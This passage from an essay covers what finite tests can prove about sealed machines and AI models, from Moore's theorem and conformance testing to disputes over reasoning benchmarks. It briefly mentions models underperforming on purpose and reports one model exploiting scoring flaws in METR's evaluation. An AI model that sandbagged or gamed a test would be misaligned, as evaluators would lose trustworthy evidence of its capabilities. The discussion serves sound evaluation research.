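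Critics and defenders of a system could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance which results would count as evidence for which conclusions. Similarly, when Turney answered French's questions, he fixed each search and his method of turning the results into ratings before he ran anything, and allowed himself one try per question. For a new set of Winograd schemas, the two sides could agree on how to choose the sentences, how much the system may practise on similar ones, whether it must get both sentences of a pair right, and what score counts as human performance.

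The critic should also say how likely a system without understanding is to reach that score. If the critic says 5%, a pass will be strong evidence that the system understands, provided that systems with understanding usually pass. If the critic says 90%, a pass will be weak evidence, and the critic should ask for a harder test before anyone runs this one. After a pass, the critic may still discover an unforeseen shortcut, but would then have to produce new sentences on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Likewise, if the system failed, its defenders couldn't blame wording they had accepted beforehand unless they showed that better wording raised the score.

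## What a finite number of questions can prove

Critics and defenders who agree on a test in advance still have to decide how many questions to ask. Most claims about a capability cover more cases than anyone could check. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers have studied what an examiner can prove about a machine that she can question but not open.

Edward Moore laid much of the groundwork in a 1956 paper on "sequential machines". Such a machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state is its only memory. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. A coin unlocks the turnstile without any visible response. The bar doesn't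 move if someone pushes it while the turnstile is locked. When the turnstile is unlocked, a push lets the person through and locks it again.

### Moore's theorem

Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a sealed machine, some different machine would have given the same responses. Two machines are different here if some sequence of inputs, perhaps one nobody has tried, makes them respond differently.

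Suppose the longest sequence the examiner tries, counting from when the machine is switched on, has 1,000 inputs. A second turnstile could count its inputs, behave normally for the first 1,000 and then let everybody through free. Her results fit both turnstiles. A longer test would expose the second turnstile, but not one that counts past the end of that test.

Maguire, Moser and Maguire show in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence* that a finite number of questions can't prove that a machine gives the right yes-or-no answer to every possible question, even if the observer chooses each question in light of earlier answers. Suppose she accepts a machine after hearing its answers to *n* questions. A second machine could give the same answers except to one question she didn't ask, which it gets wrong. She would ask it the same *n* questions, hear the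 same answers and wrongly accept it. An observer who rejects every machine avoids this mistake, but she wrongly rejects any machine that gets everything right.

Maguire and colleagues still think a finite test can give strong evidence of intelligence. Their proof shows that the observer could always be wrong, but it doesn't show that she probably is.

A finite test can also prove some claims outright. If the turnstile once lets someone through without a coin, it can do so. A thousand refusals don't prove that it never will. So whether a finite test can show that a capability is missing depends on how people define the capability:

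- If the capability is doing something for at least one input, a single success proves that the machine has it. Proving that it lacks it means ruling out success on every input.
- If the capability is succeeding on every input, a single genuine failure proves that the machine lacks it. No finite number of successes proves that it has it when the range of inputs is unlimited.

If a machine gets one sum wrong, and nobody mistyped the question, then it doesn't add all numbers correctly. Trying wrong passwords, however many, can't show that a machine has no password, because one that nobody tried might work.

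### What a limit on states adds

A turnstile needs more than 1,000 states to count to 1,000. If the examiner knows from a turnstile's design that it has only two states, she can tell without trying 1,001 inputs that it doesn't count to 1,000.

This is an example of a general rule. If one machine has *n* states, another has *m*, and some sequence of inputs makes them respond differently, then a sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 1 inputs will too. To prove this, we can group the states of both machines by their responses to each individual input, then split the groups by their responses to sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on. Once adding another input splits no group, longer sequences won't split any either. If any of the states differ, individual inputs already produce at least two groups, and there can never be more than *n* + *m* groups, so the splitting must finish by the time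 the sequences have *n* + *m* − 1 inputs.

For two turnstiles with two states each, this limit is three inputs. An examiner who tries all eight three-input sequences of coins and pushes can prove that a sealed two-state machine always behaves like the turnstile.

M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, independently found a shorter test, now called the W-method. It compares a sealed machine with a specification, which is a complete description of how the machine should behave. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives the set of tests *T* as

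*T* = *P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*

*P* contains sequences that lead to each state of the specification. *I*^(≤*k*+1) contains every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states that the sealed machine might have. *W* contains sequences that distinguish the specification's states. The dots mean that the examiner joins one sequence from each set end to end. She returns the machine to its starting state before each test.

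For the turnstile, *P* consists of the empty sequence and a single coin, and *W* needs only a push. If the machine has no extra states, the method gives three tests, after leaving out any that are the beginning of a longer one:

| Inputs | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Push, push | Stays shut, stays shut |
| Coin, coin, push | Nothing, nothing, lets someone through |
| Coin, push, push | Nothing, lets someone through, stays shut |

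A first push gets a different response before and after a coin, so the machine has at least two states, and the examiner already knows that it has at most two. The final push in each test shows which of the two states the machine had reached, so together the tests determine what every input does in both states. A machine that passes is therefore equivalent to the specification. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses that this is a strong result, because the two give equal outputs on infinitely many input sequences. With eight inputs, the examiner has proved that the turnstile can never let through more people than have paid.

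The proof fails if the machine might have a third state. A faulty turnstile, for example, could also unlock after two pushes in a row on the locked bar. It would pass all three tests, because none of them includes a third push. If the examiner allows for one extra state, the method gives six tests, and one of them, three pushes, exposes the fault.

### The cost of extra states

Each additional state that the turnstile might have doubles the number of tests, so *k* extra states require 3 × 2^*k*:

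| Possible extra states | Tests | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Less than a second |
| 20 | About 3 million | 3 seconds |
| 40 | About 3 trillion | 38 days |
| 60 | About 3 × 10^18 | 110,000 years |

For a specification with |*S*| states and |*I*| possible inputs, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) state in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* that the number of tests is

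*O*(|*S*|² |*I*|^(*e*+1))

Here *e* is the number of extra states, and *O* means the number of tests grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. With no extra states, the test is manageable even for a fairly large specification. The exponential growth comes from trying every sequence of *e* + 1 inputs, which Larrauri and Bloem call unavoidable. Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but they do no better in the worst case.

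The guarantee also assumes that the machine always responds the same way to the same inputs from the same state, and that its reset works. For a machine that responds partly at random, Yannakakis describes a weaker result in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, a set of lecture slides. As the examiner keeps resetting the machine and repeating the right sequence, the chance of seeing a fault approaches 1, but no fixed number of repetitions makes it certain.

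### Where a limit could come from

The examiner can't learn the limit on the machine's states from its responses, because Moore's theorem allows for another machine with more states and the same responses so far. The examiner needs other evidence, such as how the machine was built. Physics can sometimes help, as when Shieber used limits on storage to rule out a lookup table for long conversations. But a limit that rules out an enormous table may still leave far too many states for this kind of test. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware always makes the number of states finite, but that the number is too large for equivalence testing to be practical.

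Vaandrager and Melse explain that the number of states can grow fast because each additional yes-or-no value in a program's memory can double it. If a builder adds six such values to the turnstile's memory, it could have 2 × 2^6 = 128 states, 126 more than the specification. The W-method would then need about 3 × 10^38 tests.

They suggest limiting how far away the extra states can be instead of how many there are. The examiner starts from the input sequences that lead to each state of the specification, and assumes that she can reach every state of the sealed machine by adding at most *k* inputs to one of them. One of their examples, a model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system, has 55 states and 13 inputs. If *k* is 2, a sealed version could have up to 9,309 states. They prove that the W-method's tests for two extra states also find every fault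 in these much larger machines.

For ordinary programming errors, this assumption is more plausible than a limit of 57 states, but it is still an assumption about what's inside the system. Vaandrager and Melse say that researchers don't yet know how often real faults satisfy it.

### The combination lock

A builder can hide a behaviour by making it appear only after a long sequence of inputs that the examiner is unlikely to try. Moore's example was a combination lock. Suppose a machine prints "closed" after every attempt except one particular sequence of 12 digits. Each wrong attempt rules out only that sequence, so the examiner may need to try all 10^12 possibilities. At a million attempts a second, this takes about 12 days. With a 20-digit combination, it could take about three million years.

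Yannakakis calculates that a lock with *n* states and *d* possible inputs may take *d*^(*n*−1) attempts to open. The 12-digit lock needs only 13 states, one for the start and one for each correct digit in turn, so the search can be long even when the tester knows the machine is this simple.

The search takes so long because almost correct sequences get the same response as completely wrong ones. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, the examiner could find the digits one at a time, in no more than 10 × 12 = 120 attempts. Similarly, an examiner can search efficiently for a hidden capability if near misses produce partial success, but otherwise has to rely on luck or a very long search.

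Reading the lock's program may reveal the combination immediately, but not always. A programmer can store the combination in a scrambled form, as websites do with passwords, so that the machine can check each attempt against it but nobody knows how to unscramble it. Someone who reads the program then learns that a combination is stored, but not what it is. After that, a long series of failed attempts is no longer evidence that there is no combination.

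### What a random sample shows

An examiner who can't try every input can still estimate how often a machine fails. Suppose that she draws 3,000 inputs at random, independently of one another, and finds no failures. If the machine failed on 0.1% of such inputs, the chance of this result would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

Higher failure rates would make the result even less likely. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Examiners who use this method will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n*. To show that a machine fails less than once in a million inputs, she would need about three million trials without a failure.

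The same arithmetic applies when a system never succeeds. If it fails all 3,000 tasks, she can put its success rate on tasks of that kind, given in the same way, below about 0.1%. This may be enough for her to decide against using it for those tasks. It doesn't show that the system would also fail if she gave it the tasks another way.

In the combination lock example, the chance that 3,000 different random sequences include the right one is only three in a billion. The examiner will almost certainly report, correctly, that the machine opens on fewer than 0.1% of random sequences, even though someone who knows the combination can open it every time.

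Near-copies of a question don't count as independent trials. If a tester writes 100 versions of each of 30 questions, and the system gets either all 100 versions of a question right or all of them wrong, she has run only 30 independent trials. A perfect score then shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### What reading the program can prove

An examiner who can read a machine's program doesn't have to rely on its answers. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can tell from the code, for every possible program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, such as adding every pair of numbers correctly. His theorem covers any such property that some programs have and others lack.

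The proof relies on a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936. No general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program adds. To find out whether program *P* finishes on input *x*, somebody could write a new program that runs *P* on *x* until it finishes, then adds whatever two numbers the user enters. The new program adds if *P* finishes and never answers if it doesn't. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore show whether *P* finishes, which Turing's result rules out.

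Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle an engineer could follow a program on it until the program finished or returned to an earlier state, but there are usually too many states for this to be practical. The theorem also doesn't rule out proving what a particular program does. For example, an engineer can prove that the carrying machine adds numbers of any length, if it has room for them, by showing that it handles every column correctly whether or not there is a carry.

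An engineer can also prove that a machine lacks a capability. Suppose a machine with *n* states reads opening and closing brackets one at a time and has to decide whether they match. Because it has only *n* states, there must be two different numbers of opening brackets, *a* and *b*, both at most *n* + 1, that leave it in the same state. It then responds identically to whatever follows. If it correctly accepts *a* opening brackets followed by *a* closing ones, it will also accept *b* opening brackets followed by *a* closing ones, which don't match. So no machine with a fixed number of states can check brackets nested to every depth, although one with a million states could still check any expression that people are likely to write.

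Another example is the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose that it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

0 ≤ *t*,  *w*₁ > *t*,  *w*₂ > *t*,  *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*

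But if both weights are greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work and training can't help.

These proofs cover every possible input, but only for the machine they describe. A few connected neurons can do what a single neuron can't. The machine that checks brackets could handle any depth of nesting if it could keep a tally on an unlimited supply of paper. Before relying on a proof, an examiner has to make sure the proof accounts for everything the system can use.

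### What a claim of absence requires

The evidence needed to show that a system can't do something depends on how many cases the claim covers. If there are few enough, an examiner can test them all. For example, a lock that accepts only four-digit codes and resets reliably has 10,000 possible codes, so an examiner can prove that none of them opens it by trying each one.

Knowledge about other parts of a system can also reduce the testing needed. Larrauri and Bloem consider a sealed component that receives all its inputs from a component whose design is known. The examiner needs to test only the sequences that the known component can send. In experiments on combined machines with up to a thousand states, their approach clearly outperformed testing methods that ignore this knowledge. The conclusion holds only while the two components stay connected, because a different machine may send the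 sealed component untested sequences.

If there are too many cases to check, showing that a system will never do something requires either a proof from how it is built or a limit on its number of states low enough to allow a complete test. Without either, the examiner can still claim, for example, that the system succeeds on fewer than 0.1% of tasks drawn in a certain way. She can also report that a search found nothing and how thorough it was.

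## How to read passes and failures by AI systems

A thorough search for an AI model's capability has to vary the questions, their wording, the tools the model can use, how much it may write and how the examiner marks its answers. Each of these can affect whether the model passes.

### Competence and performance in machines

Noam Chomsky distinguished speakers' competence, which is their knowledge of a language's grammar, from their performance, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Most English speakers struggle to follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. They know the grammar, but it's hard to keep three unfinished clauses in mind at once.

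Firestone applies the distinction to comparisons between people and machines, which he thinks are unfair if only one side faces a particular obstacle. For example, researchers have made images that look like static to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as animals. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "static". Firestone and a colleague asked people which label a machine would choose for such images, and people often picked the machine's actual choice.

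A language model can fail a test because of demands that the task adds to the ability it is meant to test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on these demands. For example, a small model may assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, yet answer wrongly when asked which one is grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers look for both false passes and false failures in people, but almost only for false passes in language models.

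On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried under suitable conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) points out that this account excludes lucky passes and gaming of the test, and allows for obstacles that hide a capability. On this account, a failure counts against a capability only if the conditions were suitable and the model was trying. Models can underperform deliberately, so examiners need some reason to think that a low score reflects a real attempt.

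The account doesn't settle which conditions are suitable. If the examiner puts the answer in the prompt, any model that can copy will succeed. Help should remove an obstacle without doing the work being tested, and people can reasonably disagree about where that line falls. Stating the conditions in the claim avoids some of these disputes. For example, most adults can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads but can on paper, and these two claims don't contradict each other.

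### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that AI models can't reason. The study tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because a model may have seen published exam questions during training, and because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules.

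The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, and the player has to move the stack to the third peg. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the player has to move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, and afterwards move them all back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes

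*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1 moves

Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A program checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

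Three other results suggested that the collapse wasn't only a difficulty with long answers. As the models approached it, they wrote less working, although they had plenty of room left to write more. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle. And Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models don't develop reasoning that carries over to harder problems. They also suggested that the models might have seen fewer river-crossing puzzles in training because these are rarer on the web.

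### Answers too long and puzzles without solutions

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the failures came from the design of the test. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with writing most of the paper. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. A 12-disk solution then needs about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 and a 15-disk solution about 330,000. The output of at least one model included the explanation that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

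Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models scored zero for not solving them. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't all get across.

Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but most of the failures came on smaller ones. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the output limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made illegal moves early in the list, with the first at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. A model that stops to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, so stopping early doesn't explain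 these mistakes. The researchers also removed towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. Their main finding still held, because most models had already failed to get three pairs across.

In his own test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models could state the method, which a list of moves tests only indirectly.

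But a model could pass Lawsen's test from memory. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues note that such solutions are probably in the models' training data. Writing a program for a puzzle with newly invented rules would be better evidence that a model can work out a method.

### Small slips in long solutions

A sharp collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *L* moves without a mistake with probability *p*^*L*. In the Tower of Hanoi, *L* roughly doubles with each disk:

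| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will seem to collapse as the tower grows from five disks to eight, even though its error rate per move stays the same. Its first mistake will also tend to come early, whatever the size of the tower. The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues report therefore fit a constant error rate but count against Lawsen's explanation.

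The same arithmetic weakens an argument in a later study of nine puzzles, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Utsho, Ameen and colleagues expect real reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles get harder, and treat an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Yet the formula they give, *p*^*L*, predicts an abrupt collapse without any change in how the model works. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed the study's fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro was among those that failed, but it passed about 80% of the tests overall and solved logic problems up to the sixth level, so failing one puzzle is poor evidence that such a model can't reason at all.

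Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the explanation by removing the need to plan. They gave models a list pairing common words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The largest model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

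The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, a decline the simple formula leaves out. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and found that the models then made more mistakes of their own. Reasoning models did not show this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could carry out 432.

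This suggests another explanation for Apple's finding that the models did no better when given the method. If a model already knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out, stating the method won't help. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks shouldn't count as an inability to reason, which is fair if reasoning means finding a method. But carrying out a method reliably is also a capability, and the models in Apple's study lacked it for eight disks under the test conditions.

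Some failures involve more than slips. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, then more invalid moves. At move 63 it announced that all the disks had reached the last peg. One slip could explain the first illegal move, but a model that was keeping track of the disks wouldn't have announced that it had finished.

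### Changing the conditions of the puzzle

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) re-tested Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position already reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers infer that the length of a single answer wasn't the whole problem. Small slips could still explain the failures, because the model had to make just as many correct moves overall and one mistake still spoiled the attempt. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often going in circles without breaking a rule.

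The model did much better on river-crossing puzzles that had solutions. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four people. Its hardest case was five pairs in a boat that held three. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. A long solution can therefore be easy, so the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

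Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further with the Tower of Hanoi. Their system solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They supplied the strategy and asked for a single move in each request. The system repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins with probability

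1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the system would complete the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. This assumes that repeated answers are independent. The system threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, to make shared mistakes less likely.

The researchers found that fairly small models without long written reasoning were enough for this, so eight disks was not the limit for systems people could build from language models. But the result doesn't show that a model could have solved the puzzle alone, because people supplied the strategy, divided up the task and wrote the voting program. Whether "the model" can solve a 20-disk tower depends on whether the claim includes that help.

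### Scores that changed with the test set-up

The same question arises for the programs that developers now put around most models. These programs write the prompts, run tools and keep track of what has happened so far. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call such a program a "harness" in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like tasks in which a system must discover the rules itself. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the first figure to compare models from different companies.

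Almost all of the failures under the standard harness were therefore false failures, if the claim is about what Astra can do with suitable software. The lower score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models under equal conditions. How much of the higher score reflects the model's own ability also depends on what the software does. General help with memory removes an obstacle, whereas features tuned to these particular games would solve part of the task for the model.

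Marking can also turn a success into a failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, and a computer marks each solution by running tests on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is more than 16% of the whole set.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults can combine. If a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a good programmer who chooses another name will fail, while a model that remembers the original solution will pass. A failure on such a problem is therefore weak evidence of poor programming ability, and a pass may reflect memory.

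### Right answers from shortcuts

The standard examples of false passes by language models date from 2019. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote sentences that exposed BERT's reliance on shared words. After they added similar sentences to its training data, BERT learned to handle most of them. Its earlier failures therefore reflected what it had learned from the original data and did not show the limits of what a network of its kind could learn.

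Copies of BERT with nearly the same test score can have learned different things. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies on the same data, varying only random details of the training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the original test, but on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

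Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined BERT's surprisingly good result on a test of argument comprehension. Each item gave a claim and a reason, and the model had to choose which of two further statements linked them. For example, "People can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly only if other search engines don't redirect to Google. BERT's best run scored 77%, three percentage points below the average for people without training.

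Niven and Kao found that BERT could score as much as 71% when it was given only the two statements to choose between, without the claim or the reason. The task was to pick the statement that links the reason to the claim, which can't be judged without seeing them, so BERT must have relied on cues in the wording. Words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct statement. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that these words no longer favoured either choice. BERT's score fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

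Later models relied less on these shortcuts. Tu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, traced much of the improvement to a few training examples in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Models pre-trained on large amounts of text could generalise from those few examples, but when the researchers removed those examples, the models did as badly as models without pre-training. As with the Winograd schemas, a shortcut found in BERT is therefore a reason to check a newer model for shortcuts, but not evidence that the newer model uses one.

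### Good routes without a coherent map

A model can also do well on a task without learning what its success seems to require. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the models produced a route turn by turn. Almost every turn was legal, which might suggest that the models had learned a map of the city.

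The researchers treated the city as a machine with a finite number of states, like the turnstile in Moore's theory. Each state combines a location with the destination. Two routes that lead to the same state should have the same legal continuations, and routes that lead to different states should differ in at least one. A model with a coherent map would satisfy both rules.

The models that learned from the shortest routes did badly on both. When two routes led to the same place, the models treated them alike only about 10% of the time. The map the researchers drew from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets.

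The missing map also affected performance. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one, as a detour would. When they replaced only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

These results don't rule out that such networks can learn a map. Models trained on random journeys did much better, scoring about 50% on pairs of routes to the same place and handling detours well. Random journeys contain more information about the city because they cover streets and turns that the shortest routes avoid. The test on pairs of routes is also strict, because a difference in a single continuation can be enough for two routes to count as treated differently. People also find their way around cities using mental maps with many errors.

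The detour results are harder to dismiss, since a navigator needs to cope with detours. The original score was good evidence that the models could give legal directions on ordinary journeys, but poor evidence that they could find their way after a wrong turn, which the test had not required. Vafa and colleagues discovered this by setting a task that a system following routes would handle differently from one using a map, without needing to look inside the models.

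### Definitions without understanding

People set exams on the assumption that certain mistakes go together. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the assumption formally. Let *f*(*x*) be someone's judgement about whether *x* is an example of a concept, and let *f** be the correct judgement. Let *H* be all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A small set of questions *K* is enough to test people if

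*f* ∈ *H* and *f*(*x*) = *f**(*x*) for every *x* in *K* together imply *f* = *f**

In other words, people who answer those questions correctly don't misunderstand the concept elsewhere. This resembles the limit on the number of states that lets a finite test prove how a sealed machine behaves. If a model can misunderstand in ways that people don't, its *f* may lie outside *H*, and the same questions prove much less. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "Potemkin understanding" when a model answers the questions correctly but misunderstands the concept in one of these ways. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

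In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

To find out how common such cases were, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed to use it at a rate of 0.55 when classifying examples and 0.40 when producing or editing them.

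The first of these figures, 0.55, is twice the models' error rate. Guessing would get half of the classifications wrong, so the researchers doubled the rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The models were therefore wrong about 28% of the time.

The comparison with people is also open to question. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and still fail to find one in a new game. To show that the models' mistakes were unlike human ones, researchers would need to give people the same tasks and look only at those who had defined the concept correctly. Some of the literary tasks depend on syllables or rhyme, which are harder for a system that processes text as tokens to judge. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

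A student's good definition of a concept suggests that the student can recognise examples of it, because teachers have seen that the two abilities go together in people. A model may have read the definition thousands of times, so examiners should test separately whether it can use the concept.

### When developers build a system to pass

A pass is strong evidence when systems without the capability usually fail. Selection can make this false even for a good test. Suppose that a capable model passes with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.05, so that a pass is 18 times as likely from a capable model. A developer now trains 50 incapable versions and presents one that passes. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

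1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

With 50 capable versions, the chance that at least one passes is almost exactly 1. The developer's pass is therefore only about 1.08 times as likely if the versions are capable as if they aren't, so it hardly changes the odds. If the chosen version then takes a fresh test of the same quality, a pass is again 18 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, because the developer didn't use that test to choose the version.

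Training can have the same effect even if nobody chooses among finished models. If developers reward a model for passing tests, they reward anything that produces a pass, including exploiting a flaw in the marking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

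When the model exploits a flaw in the scoring system, counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may also be wrong, because the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. Finding the flaw can take considerable skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure. METR didn't regard its figures for the model as robust. Repairing the flaw and running the task again is better than counting the attempt either way.

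### Checks on both kinds of error

Altered test items, such as Niven and Kao's, can reveal that a system relies on a shortcut. Researchers should also test people on both the original and altered items, in case the alteration made them harder.

Testing models on questions they haven't seen helps to separate skill from memory, but these results also need to be compared with people's, in case the new questions are harder. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while people did better, so the newer questions were probably not harder. The researchers suggest that some of the 2024 questions were in the models' training data.

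A system may fail a test even though it has the capability. To reduce this risk, an examiner can rephrase the question, allow a longer answer, provide tools or train the model briefly on the format. But if the examiner tries 50 prompts and reports only the best score, that score may be inflated by selection, as it may be when a developer picks the best-scoring of several models. To avoid this, the examiner can choose the prompt using one set of items and report the score on another.

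When nearly every model passes a test, scores can't distinguish the models, but records of their attempts may. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that such records still contained information about how capable the models were. In some subjects, the useful information was in the models' reasoning and tool use, not in the messages they wrote.

Human baselines also depend on test conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on an earlier ARC test, warns that its average scores come from internet workers paid at a particular rate. Higher rewards for correct answers, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed them. The study distinguishes these averages from human competence, meaning whether any person could in principle solve the problem. Comparing a model's single hurried attempt with the best that any person can do exaggerates what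 the model lacks, while comparing its best result from many attempts with the average of tired volunteers understates it.

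## How the question has been handled for animals and people

Psychologists had to tell real ability from shortcuts long before language models existed. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, presented a horse named Hans that seemed to read, add and know the calendar. Hans tapped out his answers with a forefoot, and he answered correctly for other people even when von Osten was away, so a deliberate trick seemed unlikely.

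### Clever Hans

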